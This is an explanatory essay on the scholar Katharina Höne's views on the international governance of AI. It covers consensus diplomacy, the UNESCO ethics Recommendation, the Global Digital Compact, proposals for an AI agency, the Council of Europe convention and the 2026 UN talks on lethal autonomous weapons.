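# Katharina Höne on the international governance of AI and multilateral diplomacy

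## Höne's work and her account of AI as a subject of diplomacy

The international governance of artificial intelligence is the attempt by states to agree on how people may build and use AI, through treaties, declarations of principle or new institutions. Much of this happens through multilateral diplomacy, in which many states negotiate at once, usually within an organisation such as the United Nations. Katharina Höne is a scholar of international relations who has written about AI as a subject of this diplomacy. She is interested mainly in the diplomats who have to negotiate about AI, including what is on their agenda and how nearly two hundred governments can agree on any of it.

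### Career and publications

Höne took a master's degree in diplomatic studies at the University of Leicester and a doctorate in international relations theory at Aberystwyth University. She then worked for DiploFoundation, a Swiss-Maltese non-governmental organisation that trains diplomats in internet governance and digital policy. Her early work there was largely teaching. The Washington think tank ITIF, in its profile *Katharina Höne*, credits her with an eight-week online course on negotiation skills and a ten-week course on education diplomacy. She also led a project on data diplomacy with Barbara Rosen Jacobson for Finland's foreign ministry. She later became DiploFoundation's Director of Research and held the post until July 2023. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Katharina Höne*, a profile from her time as director, she had trained officials or done research for the African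 Union, the European Union's diplomatic service and the foreign ministries of Finland, Namibia and South Africa, among others.

The Finnish ministry also commissioned the work by Höne most relevant here, *Mapping the challenges and opportunities of artificial intelligence for the conduct of diplomacy*, which DiploFoundation published in January 2019. Höne and her colleagues wrote different chapters, so only part of the report is her own argument. She presented the full report at its launch on 28 January 2019, which more than 150 people attended, and wrote an account of the event with Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that co-hosted it.

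Höne ended her presentation by suggesting that foreign ministries develop indicators to measure their own work on AI, give all staff a general understanding of the subject, and set up a small "AI and big data unit" with the freedom to experiment, as she and Chivot recount in *Event Recap*. Philippe Lorenz, who worked on AI and foreign policy at the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, disagreed with the proposal for a unit on the same day. He thought that one small unit could not deal with everything AI would bring, and that ministries would have to reorganise and recruit outside their usual channels. Their positions are closer than they look, because Höne proposed the unit as a first step and paired it with training for everybody else.

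Her other publications are mostly on related subjects. They include a 2018 study of science diplomacy at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, a 2019 paper on AI and mediation, and work on how the pandemic changed multilateral meetings. After DiploFoundation she moved to DLR Projektträger, a German organisation that manages research programmes for public bodies, where she wrote an academic article on how states deal with technology companies. She has published little on negotiations about AI itself, mainly her chapters of the 2019 report and a written interview with the Brazilian journal CEBRI in September 2023.

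### Topic, tool and environment

In that interview, *I would hope that the future of digital diplomacy is less naïve* (2023), Höne gave her general view of AI and international relations using a typology that also underlies the 2019 report. She credits it to Jovan Kurbalija, the head of DiploFoundation, who devised it for diplomacy and digital technology generally. AI can be a tool for diplomats, such as a chatbot that answers citizens' questions to a consulate. It can be a topic of negotiation, as in the talks on autonomous weapons. It can also change the environment in which diplomacy takes place by shifting power between states, for which her example is the rivalry between the United States and China.

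The typology reached readers outside DiploFoundation within the year. In October 2019, Corneliu Bjola, who studies digital diplomacy at Oxford, drew on it in *Diplomacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank.

Höne recommends these categories only as a first orientation, because they overlap in practice. In a 2020 blog post, for example, she wrote that software which speeds up research before a negotiation could help small and developing states compete with larger ones. The software is a tool, but if she is right about its effect, it also changes the environment. A change in the environment, such as a shift in the balance of power, may also lead a government to put AI on the agenda or keep it off.

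The 2019 report contains a second typology, borrowed from science diplomacy, the field that studies how scientific and diplomatic work support each other. Bjola and Kornprobst (2025) give the original version in *Studying Tech Diplomacy*. In "science in diplomacy", scientists advise foreign ministries. In "diplomacy for science", diplomats make it easier for scientists to cooperate across borders. In "science for diplomacy", scientific cooperation improves relations between states that may otherwise be on bad terms. Kurbalija's scheme mostly concerns how AI affects diplomacy. Applying the science diplomacy typology to AI usefully adds "diplomacy for AI", which covers what diplomats can do for AI, such as arranging for countries to share research.

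### What AI puts on the agenda

Of the three categories in Kurbalija's typology, "topic" most directly concerns negotiation between states. AI changes items that diplomats were already discussing and adds new ones to the agenda.

One old item is the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, the targets on poverty, health and other matters that member states set in 2015 for 2030. Diplomats negotiating about them now have to consider whether AI will help poorer countries reach the targets or leave them further behind. Sini Paukkunen, who headed policy planning at the Finnish ministry, raised the goals in her opening remarks at the 2019 launch for roughly this reason.

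The new items include lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and ethical standards for AI. LAWS are weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, although states still dispute the exact definition. A body of states called the Group of Governmental Experts has led the talks on LAWS in Geneva since 2017. The member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding Recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.

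In the 2019 report these items fall under three themes: the economy, security, and human rights and ethics. The themes call for different kinds of bargaining. At the report's launch, Maaike Verbruggen, then a doctoral researcher on international security, argued that AI is not a zero-sum game, especially in its economic uses, and that talk of an "AI arms race" could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If Verbruggen is right, a government that uses the language of security in talks on trade or research makes a deal harder to reach. Höne shares some of this caution, and in 2023 she still wrote of the "so-called" arms race.

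Rights and ethics also differ, though the report puts them under one theme. Brian Parai of Canada's foreign ministry pointed out at the launch that states have already defined human rights and agreed on them internationally, while debates on ethics lack that agreed basis. A diplomat who objects to an AI system on privacy grounds can therefore appeal to treaties that other governments have signed, but may have to negotiate a definition of fairness before objecting that a system is unfair.

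In the 2023 interview, Höne explains why a technology itself, and not only its uses, should be a matter for negotiation. She grants that any tool can serve good or bad purposes, as a hammer can build or destroy. But she also quotes the historian Melvin Kranzberg, who held that "technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral". People make many decisions in building and deploying an AI system, and some of those decisions have political consequences long before anyone misuses the product. Rules about use alone would therefore come too late, and the people and institutions making the earlier decisions have to answer for them. This does not establish which decisions states should negotiate about and which they can leave to national law.

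### Consensus

Höne is more hopeful than many observers that states can agree on general principles for AI, partly because of how she defines consensus. She learned from Geoff Berridge, who taught her diplomacy, that consensus is not the same as unanimity. States reach consensus on a text when none of them objects within a given time, so they do not all have to say yes.

Suppose that all 193 members of the United Nations are considering a declaration on AI, and the chair circulates a final draft with a deadline. If 120 states have spoken in favour by then and 73 have said nothing, the declaration passes by consensus, although more than a third of the members never endorsed it. If 192 states speak in favour and one objects, it fails. Under a simple majority, the declaration would have passed in both cases, even if all 73 silent states in the first case had voted against it.

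Under consensus, a reluctant government need only keep quiet for a text to pass, but any government can veto it. If one state signals that it will object to a paragraph, the others can drop the paragraph or lose the text, and they will usually drop it. Höne acknowledges that consensus "favors the lowest common denominator", especially with almost 200 states and many other voices involved, and she calls the result only a starting point for global governance. A state's silence is also weak evidence of what it will do afterwards. Some of the 73 may agree with the declaration, others may not have had the staff to study it, and a few may not intend to follow it.

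### Companies at the table

Consensus in this sense includes only states, while private companies build most of the leading AI systems. Höne's later article, *Sharing the Same Playground?*, is about this mismatch. It is part of a special issue of the journal *Global Policy* on tech diplomacy, the practices by which governments deal with large technology firms. Denmark popularized the term in 2017 when it appointed Casper Klynge as the first tech ambassador. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *What is Tech Diplomacy?*, Klynge described the big American firms as "de facto foreign policy actors" and suggested treating them as if they were states.

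Höne asked how new this was. According to science-diplomacy.eu's summary of *Sharing the Same Playground?*, she examined the strategies of Australia, Denmark, Germany, Malta, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, along with practitioners' views, to see how diplomats describe their relationship with the companies. Some still described it in terms of the multistakeholder model, long familiar from internet governance, in which governments, firms and civil society groups all take part in the discussion. Others suggested a more fundamental change, which she interprets as a "recognition game" in which, roughly, diplomats and companies work out through their dealings what standing a company has in diplomacy.

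Bjola and Kornprobst, who edited the special issue, take her to show an evolution from narrower, state-driven approaches in internet governance to broader ones that involve many kinds of actor. Her account is slightly different, because the older model she describes already included companies, and the change is in how much influence they have. But she examined how governments talk about the relationship, and a government may call a firm its partner without giving it any say over a text.

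The article complicates her case for negotiation between states but does not refute it. Nicolas Moës of the think tank The Future Society, a speaker at the 2019 launch, had gone much further. He thought the multilateral approach was failing and wanted a multistakeholder one to replace it on questions of AI, ethics and human rights. Höne has called for more intensive talks with technology companies, including on values, but in 2023 she placed them alongside agreements between states.

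### Her judgement of the technology

What diplomats should negotiate about depends on what AI can do, and Höne's statements about that have shifted. In 2019 she did not expect general AI, meaning a system able to handle the whole range of tasks that people can, in the foreseeable future, and she wanted diplomats to challenge claims that AI threatened human existence. At the launch she stressed that discussions of AI and diplomacy are exclusively about specialised AI, meaning systems designed for one task.

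A year and a half later OpenAI released GPT-3, a model that could write passable text on almost any subject. In her 2020 blog post *GPT-3 for diplomacy?*, Höne called it a huge accomplishment but doubted that it could write a usable diplomatic speech. She expected its drafts to lack overall coherence, well-chosen examples and a sense of how the wording should reflect, often implicitly, relations between two countries, because, she argued, GPT-3 maps relationships between words without understanding what they mean. She also expected that adding more text and computing power would eventually reach limits, and she suspected that diplomacy would need more specialised systems. DiploFoundation had built a specialised speech generator from small algorithms that separately found key phrases, recommended paragraphs and summarised text. Höne acknowledged that she and her colleagues had not been able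 to test GPT-3 themselves.

By September 2023, ten months after the release of ChatGPT, her tone had become graver. She wrote of the "potentially devastating and far-reaching consequences of some AI-applications" and gave them as one reason why various actors, including the UN Secretary-General, had proposed an international AI agency. She had also taken part in a UN consultation that year in a group convened by the Future of Life Institute, which is known for warning about extreme risks from AI. This is limited evidence of a change in her views, because she referred only to some applications, did not mention human extinction, and did not revisit what she had said in 2019.

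The expectation that diplomats would meet only specialised AI now looks wrong. *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes AI that drafts speeches, analyses video of Security Council debates, sorts consular emails and can simulate negotiations. General-purpose models, which developers produced largely by the scaling that Höne doubted, can now do much of this without a separate system for each job. In *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*, written for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, Pérez-Hernández describes AI that follows six UN committees at once and tracks which delegations have changed their language.

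Some of her 2020 claims have held up better. She thought that neither diplomats nor speechwriters would be replaced soon, and the Belfer Center likewise expects AI to remain a tool for diplomats in the short term. Her point that faster work does not by itself win a negotiation does not depend on the quality of the software.

The shift from single-purpose systems to general-purpose models makes AI harder to handle as a topic of diplomacy. States can discuss a system that does one job in the forum that already deals with that job, such as arms control talks for weapons or health bodies for medical software. A general-purpose model belongs in several of these forums at once, and none of them is responsible for all of it.

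## Agreement on AI principles and proposals for a world AI body

Höne spoke most directly about whether states can govern AI together in the 2023 interview, when the editors asked whether states could build a consensus on AI, given the talk of an international agency. Negotiators have since produced enough to test most of her answer.

### Consensus as a starting point

Höne argued that a global consensus on general AI principles is "very much possible". She cited the Recommendation on AI ethics, which UNESCO's members adopted in 2021, and the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation that was still being prepared. She expected the compact to contain a global consensus on AI when states adopted it in September 2024. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, was running the consultations on the compact, and Höne wrote that taking part in one had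 shown her how hard consensus is to reach.

Höne regarded such principles as only a starting point, given the pull towards the lowest common denominator. She also wanted a place to discuss AI that was open to everyone, because groups of states were drifting apart and regulating separately. She cited their different reactions to ChatGPT as an example. She turned to the agency only after making these points.

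The Compact did not yet exist in September 2023, so Höne had only the UNESCO text as evidence that consensus was possible. How UNESCO's members reached agreement therefore matters to her argument.

### How UNESCO's members agreed

UNESCO's governing conference commissioned the Recommendation in November 2019 and adopted it two years later. A group of experts wrote the first draft, and governments then negotiated the final text. In *Compromise in multilateral negotiations and the global regulation of artificial intelligence*, Michal Natorski (2024) reconstructed the talks from written positions and recorded deliberations. He found a range of liberal and "sovereignist" preferences. Sovereignist governments wanted each state to keep control over AI regulation, with only limited international cooperation. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025)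 adds that Russia and Iran repeatedly tried to obstruct the negotiations.

Natorski attributes the eventual agreement to two kinds of compromise. The first, which he calls "structural normative hybridity", roughly means that the document as a whole combines norms from rival camps. The second, "situated normative ambiguity", means that a particular passage is worded vaguely enough for governments that disagree to accept it for different reasons.

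Several passages in the Recommendation fit this description. The document is based on universal human rights, but UNESCO (2021) also affirmed that users of data must respect national sovereignty and that states can regulate data passing through their territory. Members declined to adopt a single definition of AI, arguing that it would have to change with the technology. They agreed that, "as a rule", people should not cede life and death decisions to AI systems, and left each government to decide the exceptions.

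Natorski's account supports Höne's view that states can agree, but her phrase about the lowest common denominator fits the Recommendation's legal force better than its content. The text is longer than the phrase suggests, and parts of it are blunt, such as the statement that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Governments that closely monitor their own populations let that statement pass. They gave up little by doing so, because UNESCO recommends only that states apply the text "on a voluntary basis", and a government can always deny that its own monitoring amounts to mass surveillance.

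Voting rules also helped, because UNESCO's conference can adopt a recommendation by simple majority. Russia and Iran could delay this one but could not veto it. Höne's definition, under which a single objection prevents consensus, fits forums that can decide only by consensus, such as the talks on autonomous weapons. In UNESCO and the UN General Assembly, consensus is a custom, and states can vote if it fails. This makes agreement easier to reach than her definition implies, but it also makes a state's silence harder to interpret, because some governments that raised no objection may have known they would lose a vote.

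The consensus did not include the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. The country had left UNESCO and followed the talks as an observer, so it did not adopt the text. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of 2026.

The Recommendation has been a fairly successful starting point. UNESCO promised a method for governments to assess how ready they are to implement it. Several states have adopted its principles, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), and Latin American and Caribbean governments explicitly endorsed them in the Santiago Declaration of 2023. Follow-up in that region has been uneven. Governments met again in Montevideo in 2024 and adopted a roadmap, but Natorski notes that Argentina, Costa Rica and many Caribbean countries were missing from the group of 17 that is carrying the work forward.

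### What the Global Digital Compact added

States adopted the Compact in September 2024, the month Höne had expected, as an annex to a broader agreement called the Pact for the Future. Gill's consultations were separate from the negotiations. Companies, experts and civil society groups took part in thematic sessions, including one on AI, while governments negotiated the wording among themselves and were still amending it on the day of adoption. According to Natorski, the main dispute was over the role of states in relation to everyone else. The G77 and China, the main negotiating group of developing countries, insisted that states lead the process.

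Russia made a last attempt to amend the Pact from the floor, proposing language against UN intervention in matters of domestic jurisdiction. The General Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider the amendment, then adopted the Pact without a vote. As at UNESCO, the majority could get consensus because it could vote if necessary.

On AI, the Compact adds few principles to those of 2021. States committed to AI governance in which all countries have "full and equal representation" and other parties participate meaningfully. They left implementation to governments, which may take account of "different national realities". The new commitments were to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Höne was right that the Compact would express a consensus on AI, though much of that consensus was about where to continue the discussion. The Dialogue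 is close to the open forum she had asked for.

Two General Assembly resolutions from the same year support her view that agreement is possible. The United States proposed one on safe and trustworthy AI, China proposed one on helping countries build up their AI capacity, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote. Each sponsor then formed a "Group of Friends" to follow up its own resolution. Natorski puts the American-led group at about 70 countries and the Chinese-led one at about 80, and says they tend to divide between North and South. States can evidently agree on general language about AI while still drifting apart in the way that worried Höne.

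### The climate-panel model

The idea of a scientific panel is older than the Compact. In 2018 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed an AI body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and DiploFoundation discussed the proposal in its 2019 report.

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Scientists from many countries write the assessment, which can run to thousands of pages, and other experts and governments comment on the drafts. The authors then condense the assessment into a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates go through this summary line by line until no delegation objects, with the authors present to make sure it stays faithful to the underlying science. A government that has approved a summary cannot easily dismiss it afterwards, which is most of the appeal for diplomats. However, the process takes years, and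 the wording may soften along the way.

The 2019 report records two objections to doing the same for AI: the new body would duplicate existing work, and it would harm innovation. The second is less obvious, since a panel that only writes assessments cannot forbid anything. Presumably the objectors feared that official findings about risk would lead to regulation.

France and Canada pursued the idea, and it became the Global Partnership on AI, which 14 states and the European Union launched in 2020. By then it no longer included the step that distinguishes the climate panel, in which governments negotiate a summary of the experts' findings. The partnership grew to 29 members, but Natorski reports that it suffered from French and Canadian dominance, an uncertain budget and an unclear mandate. In 2024 its members tied it more closely to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies that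 had started working on AI principles before the partnership began. In hindsight the objection about duplication looks sound, but the worry about innovation does not, given how fast AI has advanced since 2020.

### Höne's questions about an agency

By 2023 the proposals had become more ambitious. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke favourably of an agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Natorski reports that Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos counted 47 proposals for international AI institutions that year, with purposes ranging from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions and sharing benefits.

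Höne did not reject the idea of an agency, but she raised three questions about it:

- **Overlap.** The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and others already work on AI. How would a new agency relate to them?
- **Scope.** Is it useful to deal with AI in general, or should an agency have a narrower subject, such as the effect of AI on peace and security?
- **Binding force.** What could an agency achieve without binding international law behind it? She thought that it would "remain toothless", and that another advisory body issuing recommendations would not be enough.

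Höne's preferred design deals only with whether international rules on AI would be binding. She suggested an agency that would act as the secretariat of a legally binding international AI convention, and called this "a useful start". She also thought the agency might help narrow the digital divide between countries.

A treaty secretariat is usually a modest institution. The one for the UN climate convention, for example, organises the yearly conferences, collects national reports and supports the negotiations, but has no corps of inspectors like the atomic energy agency's. In Höne's design, any strong obligations or enforcement would have to come from the convention itself, and she did not say what it would require states to do, who would check compliance, or what would happen if a major AI power stayed out. States can write precise obligations for a narrow subject, but a convention on AI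 in general is likely to repeat, in binding form, the principles they have already agreed.

### What states have built since

No international AI agency exists. States have created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and a smaller group has negotiated a binding treaty at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation.

In August 2025, the General Assembly settled the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue, neither of which can bind states. In *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), written that June while governments were still exchanging drafts, Global Partners Digital expressed serious doubts that the two bodies would deliver the transparent approach based on human rights that the Compact had promised. The Panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and write a yearly summary meant to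 inform policy without prescribing it. The Dialogue brings together governments and other parties, and first met in Geneva in July 2026.

Governments do not negotiate the Panel's summary, as they do the IPCC's. The Panel can therefore work faster and write more plainly, but governments that dislike a finding will not have endorsed it. The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, so there would be no Panel if the Assembly had required consensus.

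The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is closer to what Höne wanted, since it legally binds the states that ratify it. The 46 member states negotiated it over about two years with the European Union, the United States, Canada, Japan and several other non-members, including Argentina, Peru and Uruguay. According to Natorski, governments held the most sensitive part of the talks behind closed doors at the request of the United States. The convention opened for signature in September 2024. Once it is in force, the parties will meet regularly and report on what they have done, and the Council of Europe's existing staff will serve as the secretariat.

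Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Signing does not bind a state to the treaty, and ratification has been slow. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe members. At the start of September 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, listed only one, by the European Union in May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so all three required member ratifications were still missing.

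Höne's concern about overlap applies most clearly to the Panel, which covers much of the same subject matter as the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has led that report, an assessment by experts from many countries, since before the Panel existed. The convention raises less concern about overlap because its parties will rely on an organisation that already monitors human rights treaties.

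States have chosen to address AI in general but have left out its most contentious part, military and security uses. The General Assembly confined the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military matters, and the convention exempts AI systems used for national security. In *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, Mahmoud Javadi criticised that exemption and what he called a "get-out clause". Höne gave peace and security as an example of a subject in which an agency might specialise, but these institutions mostly do not cover it.

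The convention is also less binding on companies than on governments. It applies in full to public authorities and to firms acting for them. For other private companies, each party can either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch Treaty Database, the EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act, which already regulates these companies, and Ukraine chose other measures. A binding convention of this kind may therefore do little to change how the leading AI developers behave.

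Another difficulty with Höne's design is that she called principles a starting point but did not explain how states would get from a text they can all accept to one that also binds them all. The Recommendation and the Compact have nearly universal support but are not binding. The convention will be binding, but neither China nor India has signed it. Javadi thought the convention's compromises could foreshadow trouble, or even failure, for similar efforts at the UN. That inference seems fair, because if fairly like-minded governments needed these exemptions, a negotiation that also included China and Russia would probably need more.

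### One agency or a network of bodies

Thomas Schneider, the Swiss diplomat who led the negotiations on the Council of Europe treaty, does not think one body should govern AI. In a speech at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026), he argued that AI is too broad and depends too much on context for any single institution or instrument. He compared AI to engines, which automated physical work as AI is automating cognitive work. Over 200 years, societies have developed thousands of technical, legal and unwritten norms for engine-powered machines, the roads and other infrastructure, the people who operate the machines and the people they might injure. Nobody expects one organisation to handle all of this. Countries have harmonised their rules for aviation far more than their rules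 for cars, because aviation is global.

Schneider would therefore build on existing forums, including those of the ITU, UNESCO and the OECD, and add binding and non-binding instruments where there are gaps. K4D's *Shaping the Future of AI* argues for non-binding agreements in particular, because they are quicker to negotiate than binding rules, easier for states to adapt as the technology changes, and more likely to involve companies and civil society. If that is right, the advisory bodies that Höne thought inadequate may suit AI better than a treaty would.

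Höne has not replied to these arguments in print, but her interview suggests some answers. Her first question about an agency was how it would relate to the ITU and UNESCO, so she was not proposing to replace them. A secretariat for a single convention could work alongside the existing bodies, as the climate convention's secretariat does with the IPCC and the UN's environment programme.

She could also use Schneider's own example of aviation. It is as harmonised as it is partly because states signed a binding convention in Chicago in 1944 and created a specialised agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, to develop common standards under it, which is a larger version of what she suggested. Whether AI is more like aircraft or cars probably depends on its use. A general-purpose model that a company offers in a hundred countries at once looks more like an aircraft, while software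 that grades school essays can follow local rules.

The argument about speed is weaker than it looks, at least for these two texts. UNESCO's members took two years to produce a voluntary text, and the Council of Europe's negotiators took about two years to produce a binding one. The delay came afterwards, when governments had to ratify the binding text. That delay still matters because AI changed a great deal between the end of the talks in 2024 and the EU's ratification in 2026.

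Participation in networks is also uneven, which is a weakness given Höne's wish for a forum open to all. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that only a few states take part continuously in the most important AI initiatives, although hundreds of frameworks exist. Schneider accepts that the system is complicated, and Switzerland plans to work with DiploFoundation, among others, to help "less resourced communities" navigate it before the next AI summit, in Geneva in 2027.

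Schneider and Höne both want binding law, and neither wants to discard the existing organisations, so they agree more than the choice between an agency and a network suggests. They differ on whether to pursue a single worldwide convention. Schneider's position is easier to defend at present, because such a convention would mean little without the United States, which voted against even a panel that can only write reports.

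## The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons

The Scientific Panel, the Global Dialogue and the Council of Europe's convention leave out most military uses of AI. States discuss the most contentious of these, lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), in separate talks in Geneva. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. They are a harder test of Höne's views on consensus than UNESCO's negotiations were, because a single state can block any decision and some of the participating states are developing the weapons.

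### Höne's view of autonomous weapons

Höne has written only briefly about lethal autonomous weapons. She lists them as a new item on the diplomatic agenda and is concerned that they could give one side a military advantage and that they raise an ethical problem in warfare. She appears to have published no article or blog post about the Geneva talks. In *An Algorithm for Peace?*, a commentary for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, she begins by noting that people tend to associate AI in conflict with these weapons, but she focuses on what AI could contribute to peace mediation.

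Her two concerns affect negotiations differently. A government that expects an advantage from LAWS has a reason to resist limits on them, but the ethical objection would hold even if every army had the same weapons.

DiploFoundation's 2019 report also applies an idea from these talks, "meaningful human control", to diplomacy. The idea is that a person must keep real influence over a machine's consequential decisions, above all the use of force. An officer who has three seconds to approve each target that a computer proposes is formally in control but has little real influence. A diplomat could end up in a similar position if software summarises hundreds of pages before a vote and there is no time to read them. The stakes are usually lower for the diplomat, who can often correct a mistake later, but both need enough time and information to disagree with the machine.

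### How the talks work

The CCW is a framework to which its 128 parties can add protocols on particular weapons, as they did for blinding lasers in 1995. Experts held informal meetings on LAWS in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Bruun recounts in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that the parties then created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has led the talks since 2017. Despite its name, the GGE consists of government delegations and is open to all parties. It has never had a mandate to negotiate a treaty and can only make recommendations. The parties decide what to do with its recommendations at annual meetings and at a larger review conference every five years. The GGE, the annual meetings and the review conferences all work by consensus.

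Progress was slow. In 2019 states agreed on 11 guiding principles, one of which is that international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies fully to LAWS. Moyes (2019), writing for the British organisation Article 36, objected that this "adds nothing", because no state had argued otherwise. Before the review conference of 2021, Human Rights Watch (2021) wrote that states had to decide whether to negotiate a protocol or start negotiations elsewhere. States did neither, and the GGE continued.

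In 2023 the parties gave the GGE the more specific task of formulating by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). States could write down what a treaty might contain without agreeing that there should be one. It was the GGE's first three-year mandate. The parties wanted the work done by the end of 2025 if possible, as the GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained in Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

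In den Bosch organised the work around a "rolling text". In 2024 he combined the states' proposals into a draft. Delegations suggested changes, and he revised it for the next round. By 2026 he was skipping the general debate and urging delegations not to bring up new ideas, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The GGE met formally for 30 days over the three years, in addition to many informal consultations.

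The text takes a two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit some weapons outright and regulate the rest. At consultations in January 2026, for example, one delegation wanted to prohibit systems that are unpredictable or do not allow meaningful human control. The regulations for other systems would include measures to reduce risk during development and use. The two-tier approach appeals to states that want a treaty but do not want to give up autonomy in weapons altogether. It also shifts much of the disagreement to which weapons to prohibit.

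### Disputes over definition and control

States have long disagreed about how to characterise LAWS, particularly about which functions a weapon must perform by itself to count as one. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, states began to agree at the GGE's March 2026 session that identifying a target should be one of these functions, but they still disagreed about how to word it. The wording matters because each additional function can narrow the definition. If a weapon must identify, select and attack its target by itself to count as LAWS, one that attacks targets a person has already identified may fall outside the rules.

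The other main dispute is about how much human control to require and what to call it. By March 2025 the rolling text contained the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 2*, reports that this phrase led to a debate over whether to keep it. "Context-appropriate" allows the required control to vary with the situation. A missile defence system at sea, with few civilians nearby and little time to react, might need less supervision than a drone over a city. The drawback is that each government may judge for itself what is appropriate.

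States set out their positions at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript. Russia saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions or restrictions and thought LAWS could even reduce harm in war. It accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to choose the form of that control. India warned against stigmatising new technologies and wanted more deliberation. The United States asked for more time, specialised subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. China supported further rules within the CCW but did not say whether they should be binding.

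Austria, South Africa and Panama wanted to begin negotiating. Switzerland also aimed for a legally binding instrument, though it was open to combining binding and political commitments. France was prepared to support a negotiating mandate but offered to accept a weaker one if all states could agree on it.

### The decisions of 2026

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, the last day of its final session. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The text contains a characterisation of LAWS, a requirement for control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility and accountability. The American delegate said that agreement on a characterisation had "long eluded us".

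The omissions disappointed several supporters of a treaty. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on human control and of ethical considerations. France listed further gaps, including limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. The ethical side, one of Höne's two concerns, therefore fared worse than the legal side.

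The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what should happen next. Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Guterres sent a video message urging states to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, wanted states to draft binding rules within a year. The ICRC also called on states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement released during the conference.

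Russia first blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States then proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules. Midway through the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

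Delegates announced a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday. The GGE will "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The GGE will also recommend whether that instrument should be binding, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted it and repeated its appeal for a treaty.

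### Whether consensus produced the lowest common denominator

Campaigners used almost the same words as Höne. Ziegler (2026) notes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that organisations such as Stop Killer Robots said the outcome represented the lowest common denominator. There is a good case for this view, because if all 98 supporters of a binding instrument were parties to the CCW, they made up about three quarters of its membership and still could not open negotiations on one.

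Höne's short account of consensus deals with the wording of texts, but in Geneva a state can also veto the agenda or the mandate for future work, before there is any text to weaken. Without a deal, Russia would have kept the freedom it wanted, while Austria would have lost its main forum for discussing these weapons with Russia. Supporters of a treaty therefore had more reason to give way than its opponents, and France had signalled in September that it would.

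However, states have come to agree on more over time. In 2019 they could agree on little more than that existing law applied. Seven years later they agreed on a characterisation of the weapons and an explanation of human control. The November decision was also better than what the most reluctant states had asked for. The United States had proposed five years and definitely optional guidelines, but the conference settled on two years and left the legal status open. One likely reason is that the major military powers wanted the talks to stay in the CCW, so they had to offer the other states enough to keep them there.

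These concessions were limited. The September text did not commit anyone to a treaty, so Russia could accept it while rejecting all new restrictions. Russia can also block a binding instrument in 2028. The UNESCO Recommendation is weak mainly in its legal force, but the Geneva talks also weakened the content of the text.

### Binding force and the General Assembly

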